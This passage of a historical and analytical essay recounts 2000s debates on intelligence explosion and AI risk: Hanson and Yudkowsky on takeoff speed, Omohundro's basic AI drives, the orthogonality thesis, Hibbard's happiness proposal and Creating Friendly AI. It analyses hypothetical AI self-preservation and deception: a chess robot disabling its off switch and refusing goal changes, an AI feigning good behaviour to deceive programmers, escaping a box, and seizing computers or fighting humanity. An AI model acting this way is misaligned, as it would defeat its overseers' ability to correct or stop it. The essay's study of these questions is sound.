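By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson thought that researchers would probably copy human brains into computers before anybody wrote an AI directly, and Yudkowsky thought the opposite. But their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.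 Hanson put the chance of this below 1 per cent and believed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

Hanson based his view on economic history, in which he saw long periods of steady exponential growth separated by rare transitions to much faster growth. The starting dates below come from the debate, and the doubling times come from his other writings on long-term growth.

| Growth mode | Began | Approximate doubling time |
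|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years (size of the largest brains) |
| Humans | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years (population) |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years (economy) |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years (economy) |

Hanson argued that if the next transition resembled the earlier ones, it would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to a month. The rounded figures in the table suggest a slightly slower pace, with a doubling every three weeks to three months. So Hanson also expected an explosion, but one in which the whole economy would grow together, as it did after the Industrial Revolution, when factories spread and no single inventor gained control of the world.

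Three transitions are a small sample to extrapolate from, and the table's rows measure different things (brains, people and money). Hanson himself thought there was a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### Could one project pull ahead?

Hanson doubted that one project would take over, mainly because useful innovations are numerous, mostly small and usually shared. He imagined a company called UberTool whose tools each help to improve the others. It asks investors for millions to improve the tools in secret until it is ready to emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

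The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Then he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson thought such tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate in a large community of builders and users, not one crucial idea that Engelbart had missed. He thought even seeing modern software would not have helped Engelbart much.

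A project that hides its work also cuts itself off from this community. *How far can AI jump* argues that a leader who stops sharing information to protect a lead will tend to grow more slowly. If AI approaches the human level in small steps, rivals will probably be close behind.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought the important difference was how directly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor. He compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed. If the speed were proportional to the distance covered, that distance would grow exponentially instead of linearly. In the toy model, this is the change from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1. Yudkowsky expected an AI's actual growth curve to be either nearly flat or explosive, with only a narrow range of smooth growth in between.

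Yudkowsky argued against the objection that each further gain in intelligence could take exponentially more work. He said that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human line and did not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. This is his most direct evidence on the question, but nobody has a unit for measuring such steps, so it is hard to say whether they were equal.

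He also rejected the method behind Hanson's forecast. Moore's law depends on engineers who think at human speed, so he saw no reason to expect the same rate of progress from engineers who think a million times as fast. If the next great invention were a series of drugs worth five IQ points each, he could well believe that the economy would double every seven years or so. If it were a self-improving AI with nanotechnology, he did not see why doubling should take as long as a month. He argued that predicting a one-month doubling time in both cases must be much too optimistic about the drugs and much too cautious about the AI.

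Yudkowsky cited the first molecule that copied itself as a precedent for one competitor taking everything. Everything now alive descends from it, and there was nothing for it to exchange improvements with, because nothing else on Earth was improving. An AI would start among billions of people who can already invent things, so the comparison works only if the AI is as far ahead of them as life was ahead of rocks. He also suggested, more practically, that an AI might seize poorly secured computers on the internet and then keep its rivals off them.

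Hanson replied that this theory ought to fit the past. He reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the biggest accelerations should have followed the start of natural selection and of human culture, with smaller ones after cells, sex, writing and science. The fossil record did not clearly show this. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had read too much into his account, and that fossils and population figures are a bad measure of how well evolution searches for new designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts better but needs more food may reduce the number of wolves. The wolf example is fair, but Yudkowsky's answer left his theory with very little historical evidence that could count against it. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some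 other data, since otherwise he couldn't see how anyone could be confident.

Another dispute was about what makes a mind capable. Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, had concluded that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. His next project, Cyc, was an enormous collection of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible and argued that if knowledge matters more than design, one brilliant design is less likely to cause a sudden explosion. Yudkowsky thought that almost everything in Cyc was fake knowledge, words in a tree structure that the program did not understand. He wrote that a chimpanzee's brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

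Hanson conceded that the design of an AI can affect how fast it grows. He also agreed that if an AI could explode in this way, and nobody could stop other people from trying, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a friendly one first. He found it hardest to accept that intelligence could double in something like an hour, leaving other teams no time to react. He also doubted that a single number for "smarts" could describe the abilities of very different machines.

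Yudkowsky conceded that his theory supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. He had not thought to compare his ideas with past growth rates until Hanson suggested it at a conference in Oxford that year. He wrote that he might have to discard his own causal model if Hanson had a simpler one that fitted the data.

The two debated in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky has since had much the same argument with others. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers his disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles within one year, which is at least something people could observe. Yudkowsky is sceptical, partly because he thinks regulation could keep AI from visibly changing the economy until very late.

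Hanson had more data, but Yudkowsky better explained why it might stop applying. Hanson's case against a takeover by a single project seems stronger, because almost every known technology has developed through many shared improvements. But it is not strong enough to dismiss the possibility of such a takeover. For someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning about extinction, even a chance of slightly under 1 per cent would justify far more work than anybody was doing in 2008.

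### Chalmers and the open question

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and the following year gave Good's argument a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He made each premise conditional on there being no "defeater", such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

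This is a much slower explosion than the founders had in mind. Chalmers's premises could all be true even if people had decades to react at each stage, so one can accept his argument without accepting Yudkowsky's timescale of a week.

Chalmers also pointed out that the last step assumes that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. Without it, returns may diminish. For example, the first machine might design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor might manage a 5 per cent improvement, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements would continue indefinitely, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. Chalmers thought the thesis plausible, though open to dispute.

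He could partly answer Hanson's doubt that a single number could measure intelligence. The argument needs only an ability that helps a machine create successors with more of it, provided that the other abilities people care about rise along with it. He thought the main obstacles to an explosion were likely to be a lack of motivation rather than a lack of capacity. Yudkowsky had also allowed that a machine able to improve itself might choose not to, or to do it slowly.

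Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky took up the question of returns again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and treated it as an open problem. He wanted to know how much further intelligence a mind gains when it invests its present intelligence in faster computers or better algorithms, and whether it can reinvest the gains. *New report*, the announcement of the paper, describes the issue as whether the process will "die out or blow up". Yudkowsky acknowledged that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally, although several people had written formulas for sudden accelerations in economic or technological growth.

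Yudkowsky's report offers a more careful argument from evolution than his 2008 chapter. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so natural selection will enlarge them only if the benefits of the extra tissue outweigh these drawbacks. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a long time, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that the benefit of additional brain tissue was rising, presumably because the wiring was improving and could make more use of it. He warned against treating brain size as a direct measure of intelligence.

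This is evidence that bigger brains brought high returns in survival and reproduction, perhaps because they helped people outwit one another in larger groups. But it is weak evidence of how much easier it becomes to design a mind as the designer gets smarter.

### Argued and assumed

The founders made serious arguments that machines could think much faster than brains and that slow research could end in a sudden change. They also gave reasons to think that a self-improving program would differ from any earlier invention. Their evidence for high returns to intelligence came mainly from evolution. In 2008 Yudkowsky combined these arguments with a case for caution, and by 2013 he was inviting economists to work on the problem. A 2009 panel of AI researchers was sceptical about the prospect of an intelligence explosion.

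They offered much less support for the assumption that a small team could start the process. Good began with a machine that already surpasses every human at everything, and Chalmers with one at least as intelligent as an average human. Neither argument covers a program that is worse at programming than its programmers. Until it catches up with them, people have to do most of the improving at the usual speed of AI research, and Hanson's point about thousands of small insights applies in full. SIAI's plan for a seed AI depended on finding a design so good that this stage would be short. Eurisko, the program Yudkowsky admired most, had stalled well before the end of this stage, and Lenat spent the following decades entering facts by hand.

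## Why did they think superhuman AI would be dangerous by default?

An intelligence explosion would be welcome if the resulting machine wanted what people want, but by 2003 neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom thought anybody could count on that. They did not expect the machine to hate people. In SIAI's 2010 statement, Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed robots that resent their low status as science fiction and pointed instead to the scarce resources people need to stay alive. If a superintelligence could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and had other uses for it, people would probably not survive.

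Their case combined four claims. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. Most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Human values are too complicated for a short instruction to capture. Its makers may be unable to correct a mistake in its goals once it is more capable than they are.

### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

Yudkowsky at first believed nearly the opposite. In the late 1990s he expected a seed AI to search for whatever was objectively worth doing and do it. The idea is attractive because, if there are truths about right and wrong, a superintelligence should be better than people at finding them. More intelligence would then make a machine safer, and there would be little reason to delay building one.

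Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that a superintelligence would do better than people at any ethical question that reasoning and evidence can settle. But its designers would still have to choose what it wanted. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist attempts to change this goal, and would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Such a machine might understand ethics perfectly but use that knowledge only to predict how people would react.

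Bostrom and SIAI still hoped that AI could help work out what is right. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories and had thought about it for a very long time. SIAI's 2010 statement makes a similar proposal, because an AI with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. These machines would look for what is right only because somebody had given them that goal, a step the younger Yudkowsky had thought unnecessary.

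### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky thought people overlooked this because they imagine every mind as roughly human. Old science fiction magazines sometimes had a bug-eyed monster on the cover, carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The illustrator presumably didn't consider whether a giant insect would be attracted to a human. The illustrator might answer that advanced aliens could re-engineer themselves to like soft skin, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want this. Humans have similar emotions because they share an evolutionary history. AI designs need not share one, and Yudkowsky wrote that two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

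Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, mocked arguments that jump from what an AI could do to what it will do. His example was the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. He found the same gap in the claims that AI will wipe out humanity, or save millions of lives, because it could. Anyone making either claim also has to explain why the AI would want to do it.

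*The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers would reject the thesis because they believe that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it. They may be right, but it would be rash to stake human survival on a disputed theory of moral motivation. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it counters the view that intelligence alone would make a machine good, but it doesn't estimate how often real machines would turn out bad.

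### Why a chess robot would resist its off switch

Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, gave the best-known account of how a harmless goal leads to harmful behaviour. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, described tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design would have "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro presented the paper at the first AGI conference in March 2008. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he told the audience that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. His argument applies to any system that takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve its goal.

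Self-protection is the easiest of these drives to derive. Suppose the robot's goal is to play as many good games of chess as possible, and it expects to play 1,000 more if it keeps running. A 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off tomorrow reduces that expected number by 100. Disabling the switch is therefore worthwhile if it takes less time than playing 100 games. The robot can reach this conclusion without fearing death, because it only has to recognise that it can't play chess when it is off. An article in Scientific American applies the same reasoning to a robot sent to fetch coffee.

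The robot would also protect its goal from being changed. If its owner offered to rewrite it to prefer checkers, it would judge the offer by its current goal and refuse, because after the rewrite it would play hardly any chess. Bostrom had made the same point in 2003, remarking that a friend who tries to become somebody who wants to hurt you is not your friend. SIAI argued similarly that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Bostrom and SIAI saw this as good news as well as bad, because an AI that started out Friendly would try to stay Friendly.

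Omohundro knew of exceptions, such as a machine that might delete part of its goal to save storage space. Carl Shulman, who worked with SIAI, suggested that a machine might also adopt a desire for revenge and reveal it to its rivals to deter attacks.

An AI would be driven to acquire resources because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, applies this to the chess robot, which could use more computing power and money for chess books and tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks. The robot would not need to be hostile to the banks' customers to do this, since its goal gives it no reason to care about them.

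Omohundro had expected people to agree that this was a problem and start working on safe designs. Instead, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), some people in his audiences stood up red in the face to argue.

### What a simple goal leaves out

Engineers could avoid all this by giving the machine a goal that includes everything people care about. SIAI thought this was very hard because human values are extremely complicated and people cannot see that complexity through introspection. Nobody would deliberately build the paperclip machine, but Bostrom also worried about a "false utopia", which looks desirable at first even though something essential has been permanently lost.

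Some failures would come from mistaken beliefs about how to achieve a good goal. Yudkowsky gave the example of nineteenth-century communists, many of them intelligent and well-meaning, who expected their system to make people happier. A programmer who shared that belief might build an AI to implement communism. The AI could later learn that communism made people miserable and still carry on, because its programmer had made communism its goal instead of people's happiness.

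Training examples can also leave out considerations that matter. In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky imagined training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Learning to sort them, however well, would not help it decide whether to switch off the life support of a patient who breathes but has severe brain damage. No such patients existed in ancient Greece, so the considerations that make the case difficult had no effect on how anyone labelled the pictures.

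### Hibbard's loving machines

A proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison is the period's best test case. In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because he did not want a super-intelligent machine looking for loopholes in them as a lawyer would. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the results into more intelligent machines as basic emotions, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machines had been doing and unhappiness would discourage it.

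Hibbard worried that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children and helps most where help is needed. He thought it dangerous to make machines want human company, since people sometimes want to be alone, and proposed rewarding machines when people wanted to be with them. He also ruled out giving a machine any values that served its own interests.

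He and Yudkowsky argued about the proposal for years, at first on the SL4 list. In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that such a machine could satisfy its goal with a happiness drug, or with quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people.

Hibbard answered that a machine that chased an immediate stimulus in this way would not be intelligent. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have friends, freedom, enough food and a loving family, and unhappy when they are lonely, hungry or addicted to drugs. He compared it to a baby, which begins by responding to warmth, milk and smiles, and whose simple values grow into love for its mother. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but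 did not want to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. The comparison with a baby is less reassuring than he thought, because a baby develops this love with a human brain, which his machine would lack.

By 2006 Yudkowsky was using the proposal as a cautionary example in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with molecular smiley faces in place of the mannequins. He compared it to a story, possibly untrue, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a neural network on photographs with and without tanks, and it sorted new photographs from the same collection perfectly, but it failed the army's own tests. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

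In June 2006 Hibbard objected that it was inconsistent to imagine a machine clever enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could easily tell them apart, but might still put them in the same category. If it were trained on pictures of human smiles in one category and dogs, cats and boats in the other, both "smiling human" and "anything with the shape of a smile" would fit the examples. Nothing in the pictures would show which of these the trainer had in mind.

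Hibbard agreed that "classify" was a better word than "recognise". But he argued that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to make the same distinction. He had also given up hard-wiring so that the machine would keep learning what people and their emotions were like. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise his newer work instead. Yudkowsky refused because the later papers had no equally clear paragraph to quote, but he offered a footnote.

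In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky added that the plan would fail even if the AI recognised human smiles perfectly. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it could fix their faces in permanent smiles. One reader called the smiley faces "one of the stupidest possible examples" and suggested instead the example of an AI that drugs the water supply to make everybody content.

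Hibbard (2012) admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that an AI of this kind would increase its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face argument wrong, but said that his admission made it moot.

Hibbard was right about the smiley faces, at least for a machine that keeps learning how people use words. Anything able to outwit humanity would need a good idea of what people mean by "happy". But the problem he admitted in 2012 resembles the drug Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2003 and the permanent smiles of 2008. A machine can understand happiness very well and still find that changing people is the easiest way to get the reading it aims for. Yudkowsky's general warning about simple targets therefore held up better than his favourite example, and it took him several attempts to separate the two. The exchange is weaker evidence that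 every way of training a machine must fail, because neither man tested anything and they were discussing one informal proposal.

### A mistake nobody can take back

Engineers usually find such mistakes by trying things out. Yudkowsky thought this would stop working once an AI was more intelligent than its programmers. They could change its code without its permission during development, but once it had surpassed them it would resist, because a change to its goal would interfere with the goal it already had, and it would probably win. The programmers might not notice the faulty goal before then, since pleasing people is the best way for a weak machine to get its reward.

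A reader of *Magical Categories* thought this understated the danger, because the programmers' smiles would be trivial compared with what the AI could produce later. Once the AI realised this, it would behave well mainly to deceive them. SIAI's 2010 statement includes the same possibility. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be able to stop any interference, and that even one on an isolated computer might persuade its keepers to let it out. His preliminary experimental evidence for this, the game in which Yudkowsky had played an AI in a box, is weak.

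Yudkowsky answered the common objection that such an intelligent machine would know what its makers had meant. He argued that an AI does not get to review its code and send back mistakes, because the code is the AI. Programmers could try to write an instruction to do what they mean, but they might get that wrong too. For example, an instruction to maximise their satisfaction with the code might lead the machine to rearrange their brains.

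All of this would matter less if the machine improved itself slowly.

### Does this apply to machines that people would build?

Omohundro's chess robot differs from a chess program because it considers actions in the physical world, where people can switch it off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches, so more computing power would not lead it to protect its plug. This is correct about chess programs, but Omohundro's argument applies to a system to the extent that it plans in the physical world. It is therefore wrong to call the drives universal without saying what kind of system has them.

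Omohundro expected self-improving machines to become more like his chess robot, because he thought they would look for weaknesses in their own preferences and remove them. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent can avoid every trap of this kind only by behaving as if it were maximising some measure of how good outcomes are.

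Omohundro's argument proves less than he needed. A machine can consistently prefer obeying its off switch to playing chess, and it will not drive in circles. The theorem rules out inconsistent preferences, but resistance to the switch comes from a goal that counts being off as a loss. Omohundro also warned that an intelligent machine would find ways around any barrier between it and its goal. He was probably right, which is why SIAI wanted an AI that preferred to be Friendly rather than one restrained by a separate conscience module. But his warning does not rule out engineers making obedience part of what the machine wants.

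The claim that most possible goals are dangerous has a similar weakness, because engineers do not pick goals at random. Yudkowsky's own arithmetic in *Magical Categories* shows why this matters. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 such images, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. A vast number of these fit any realistic set of training pictures, so what a machine learns depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations to others.

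But nearly all the rules that fit the training pictures would also fail on ordinary new photographs, yet trained networks often sort those correctly. Counting the possible rules is therefore not enough to predict what a network will learn. Likewise, the number of bad goals is poor evidence about which goal a particular training method will produce.

Yudkowsky had a reply to this, since he had never wanted people to reason about a typical AI. An engineer who wants a bridge to stand chooses a design and shows that it will carry the load, rather than arguing that bridges rarely collapse. He was afraid that researchers would combine algorithms that worked without deeply understanding the whole system, and assume that it would be friendly. This fairly describes how companies now train large neural networks, whose goals they do not write by hand. But it supports a more modest conclusion than "dangerous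 by default", because not knowing what goals a machine will have is a good reason for caution but does not make disaster likely.

Hibbard still thought SIAI was too gloomy. In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he pointed out that people are good at learning what others value if they spend enough time with them, and he expected very intelligent machines to be good at it too. He now looks largely right, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can easily explain why filling a galaxy with smiley faces would not create happiness.

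Rob Bensinger, a commenter on *Magical Categories*, summed up the defenders' main answer in the title of his own post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He accepted that a superintelligence would understand human values, but worried that the earlier AI that designs it might not. That AI could be clever enough to build a superior mind without understanding those values, and would then pass on the wrong goal. This order of events looks less likely now, because language models learned a great deal about everyday values before they could design their successors unaided. But understanding what people value is still different from acting on it, and a machine's good answers to questions about ethics are not enough to show that it will act on those values.

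Even a machine with the wrong goal might not attack anybody. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly defeat humanity but is not confident of it, because it must then weigh conflict against the gains from cooperating. If victory is worth 100 to the AI, cooperation 60 and defeat nothing, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. But a paperclip maximiser that expects to get one factory by cooperating, and a galaxy by winning, would fight even if its chance of winning were very small.

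## How did their research differ from mainstream AI research?

Between 2004 and 2009, most AI researchers built programs for a single task and measured how well the programs performed it. SIAI and FHI mostly wrote about machines that nobody could build yet. They could not run an experiment on a superintelligence with the wrong goal, so they relied on thought experiments, probability theory and philosophical argument. They also had no agreed way to find out which of their ideas were wrong.

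### What counted as progress

By 2004 mainstream AI researchers had largely stopped writing rules by hand. They gathered examples, let a program adjust its numerical settings until it predicted them well, and then tested it on new examples. Google's translation program, which came first in the US government's 2005 evaluation of translation from Arabic and Chinese, had learned from large collections of human-translated documents. The evaluators used a score called BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a program's output shares with human translations, so they didn't have to decide whether the program understood Arabic.

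The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge judged driverless vehicles by a race, with $2 million for the fastest to cover a 132-mile desert course within ten hours. In the first race, in March 2004, the best vehicle had travelled a little over seven miles. On 8 October, five vehicles finished, and Stanley, a Volkswagen that Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford University had fitted with sensors, won in 6 hours 54 minutes. Its lasers could identify safe ground only a short way ahead, so its software learned what that ground looked like on camera and searched the rest of the picture for similar patches. This let Stanley detect the road further ahead and drive faster.

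Netflix, then a company that rented out DVDs by post, set a purely statistical problem. In October 2006 it released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films, and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict hidden ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program. It measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. On ratings of one to five stars, Netflix's program had an error of 0.9525, so a winner needed about 0.857. Nearly three years later, a team that blended hundreds of models won with 0.8567. It beat a rival with the same score by submitting about twenty minutes earlier. Netflix never used the complete winning system, since the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

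Geoffrey Hinton's work on deep belief networks mattered more for the future of AI. Neural networks with many layers were hard to train. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained one layer at a time, so that each learned to model the activity of the layer below, and then adjusted the whole network together. Their network misread 1.25 per cent of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while the best comparable method misread 1.4 per cent. The improvement was only fifteen images, but other researchers could repeat the test and build on the method.

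Researchers could use scores like these to settle arguments quickly, because someone with an attractive but bad idea lost the race or the prize. But SIAI wanted to know whether a far more capable program would be safe, and a better score on any of these tasks was no evidence that it would be.

### Goals as guesses

*Creating Friendly AI* describes, in prose and diagrams, a goal system for an AI that nobody knew how to build. Yudkowsky distinguished supergoals, which the AI values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values only because it expects them to lead to a supergoal. In one example, the AI calculates that doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing A is worth 8.94, a difference of 14.81. If an event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E becomes a subgoal worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI later learns that E does not lead to A, E loses that value at once.

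An AI can therefore correct mistakes about its subgoals as it learns. If its goal is a wet sponge and it believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire. Once it learns that water makes sponges wet, it will use water instead, without anyone changing its goal. Mistakes about supergoals are harder to correct. Like Omohundro's chess robot, an AI that is certain of its supergoals would judge any change to them by the ones it already has, and refuse it.

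Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoals. It would treat "Friendliness" as the name of something it did not fully understand, and its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. What the programmers said would then be evidence about the real goal. He illustrated this with an action X that is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. In 72,000 of those 90,000 worlds the programmer says that X is Friendly, in 17,991 the programmer says nothing, and in 9 the programmer wrongly objects. If the programmer objects in at least half of the 10,000 worlds where X is unFriendly, an objection should leave the AI more than 99.8 per cent sure that X is unFriendly. Such an AI has its own reason to accept correction, because acting on a wrong description of Friendliness would work against the real goal.

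He tested the idea in an imagined conversation between a programmer and an AI. The programmer tells the AI to love its mummy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. If its goals are fixed, it sees no reason to listen when he protests. If its highest goal is for him to be satisfied with its goals, it offers to rewire his brain. If it takes its goals to be whatever a sane version of him was trying to give it, it accepts the correction, but only after transforming the American Midwest. In the last version, the AI has learned from earlier mistakes that it loses very little by waiting ten seconds, so it asks him first.

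Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough. If certain signals can raise or lower those probabilities, the AI may treat the signals as the goal and try to control them. For example, a number that goes up when the programmer types "yes" only measures how often the programmer types "yes", regardless of what it is called.

### Goals that survive rewriting

A seed AI would rewrite its own code, so Yudkowsky thought that inhibitions of the kind Asimov imagined could not last. If the AI found a faster sorting method in its code, it would keep the method and reinvent it if somebody took it out, but it would eventually delete as dead code any inhibition that served none of its goals. He concluded that "any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable". The AI could take a line of code only as evidence that some human had once thought the line was a good idea. Writing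 a craving for ice cream into the source code would therefore work no better than typing a message that the AI ought to want ice cream.

Yudkowsky still thought safeguards were possible, but the AI would have to agree with them. He reasoned that a young AI, if asked about another new and untested AI, would presumably recommend precautions, and that if it had no bias in its own favour it would recommend them for itself too. One precaution was a rule against hiding its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Yudkowsky would have liked a "flight recorder" that let the programmers reconstruct everything the AI had done, but he expected only very rich projects to afford one. As a cheaper substitute, he proposed a subsystem that would write readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a record the AI could not alter. He hoped that any intention to hide something would appear there before the AI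 could act on it.

The last part of the design covers mistakes by the programmers. A typist who accidentally hits "q" after the "fr" in "friendly" deletes it and carries on with the intended word. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat a bug, a bit flipped by radiation or a programmer's confusion in the same way, and to restore what the programmers had been trying to make. In the extreme case, it would replace its whole goal system if the programmers realised the design was wrong. He hoped that any competent team that started this process would end up with much the same AI, whatever the team's opinions.

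This approach works only if the AI keeps the goal of doing what its programmers meant. Someone has to build in that goal, but the work contains neither a program that has it nor a proof that a program could keep it while rewriting itself. Yudkowsky admitted that some circularity might be unavoidable, because the goal system has to approve of itself. But a paperclip maximiser would also approve of its own goal, so self-approval can keep a goal stable even if the goal is bad.

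### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky turned to what a Friendly AI should finally aim for. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of all humanity, roughly as follows:

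1. The AI models the mind of each living person in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates what each person would want with more knowledge, more time to think and the character they wish they had, after growing up further alongside everybody else.
3. It checks how far to trust each estimate. An estimate is less reliable if the person's wishes are unpredictable or contradict one another, or if the present person could not understand the result.
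4. It looks for wishes that agree. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, and preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about.
5. It works out what these extrapolated people would want in its place, which might be a different AI or no AI at all, and replaces itself with that.

If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to stop safely and call a programmer. Two days after writing the rules in the fourth step, Yudkowsky began to worry that they would make it too hard for people to agree on better rules. He published both the rules and his doubts in the paper.

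He chose this roundabout procedure mainly because he did not trust anybody, including himself, to write down the right values. If human psychology contained 245 separate drives and a programmer copied only ten of them into an AI, the AI would sacrifice the other 235 whenever they got in the way. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. He also thought that programmers had no right to more influence than anyone else. To test this, he imagined members of al-Qaeda who were competent and careful enough to build a superintelligence, and asked what advice he would give them. Neither side would want the other to write its present beliefs into the AI, but both could accept a procedure that consulted everybody and allowed for the programmers being wrong.

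Several people on the SL4 list were uneasy about the procedure. Christian Rovner, a libertarian, disliked the idea that a majority could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure could still decide to give all individuals control over their own lives, whereas a procedure that began with separate individuals could never go back. But he conceded that the majority might still be selfish after extrapolation. If 80 per cent of people did not care about fairness, they might vote to let anybody with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to forbid this in advance, because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome would be taking over the world. At most, they could appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted result. If the judge rejected it, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts, since trying many more would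 amount to choosing the result they liked.

Another problem was that a very detailed model of a person might itself be a person, whom the AI would create and then delete. Yudkowsky suggested that rougher models might be accurate enough to predict what large groups would want, but he worried that using only rougher models could bias the results. He told readers to ask him again in a year.

Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" leaves out the technical side, as he said himself. It also gives little reason to expect that people's wishes would converge. What a person would want after fifty more years of learning may depend on what they learn first and who they meet, and somebody has to choose how the AI handles this. Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' choices would make an enormous difference even if they tried to be fair, so the procedure reduces their power over the future but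 cannot remove it.

Yudkowsky thought that arguing about the resulting world was too much fun and distracted people from the technical work. He announced that SL4 members could speculate about it only if they donated to SIAI, with $10 buying 48 hours and $1,000 buying a pass until the Singularity.

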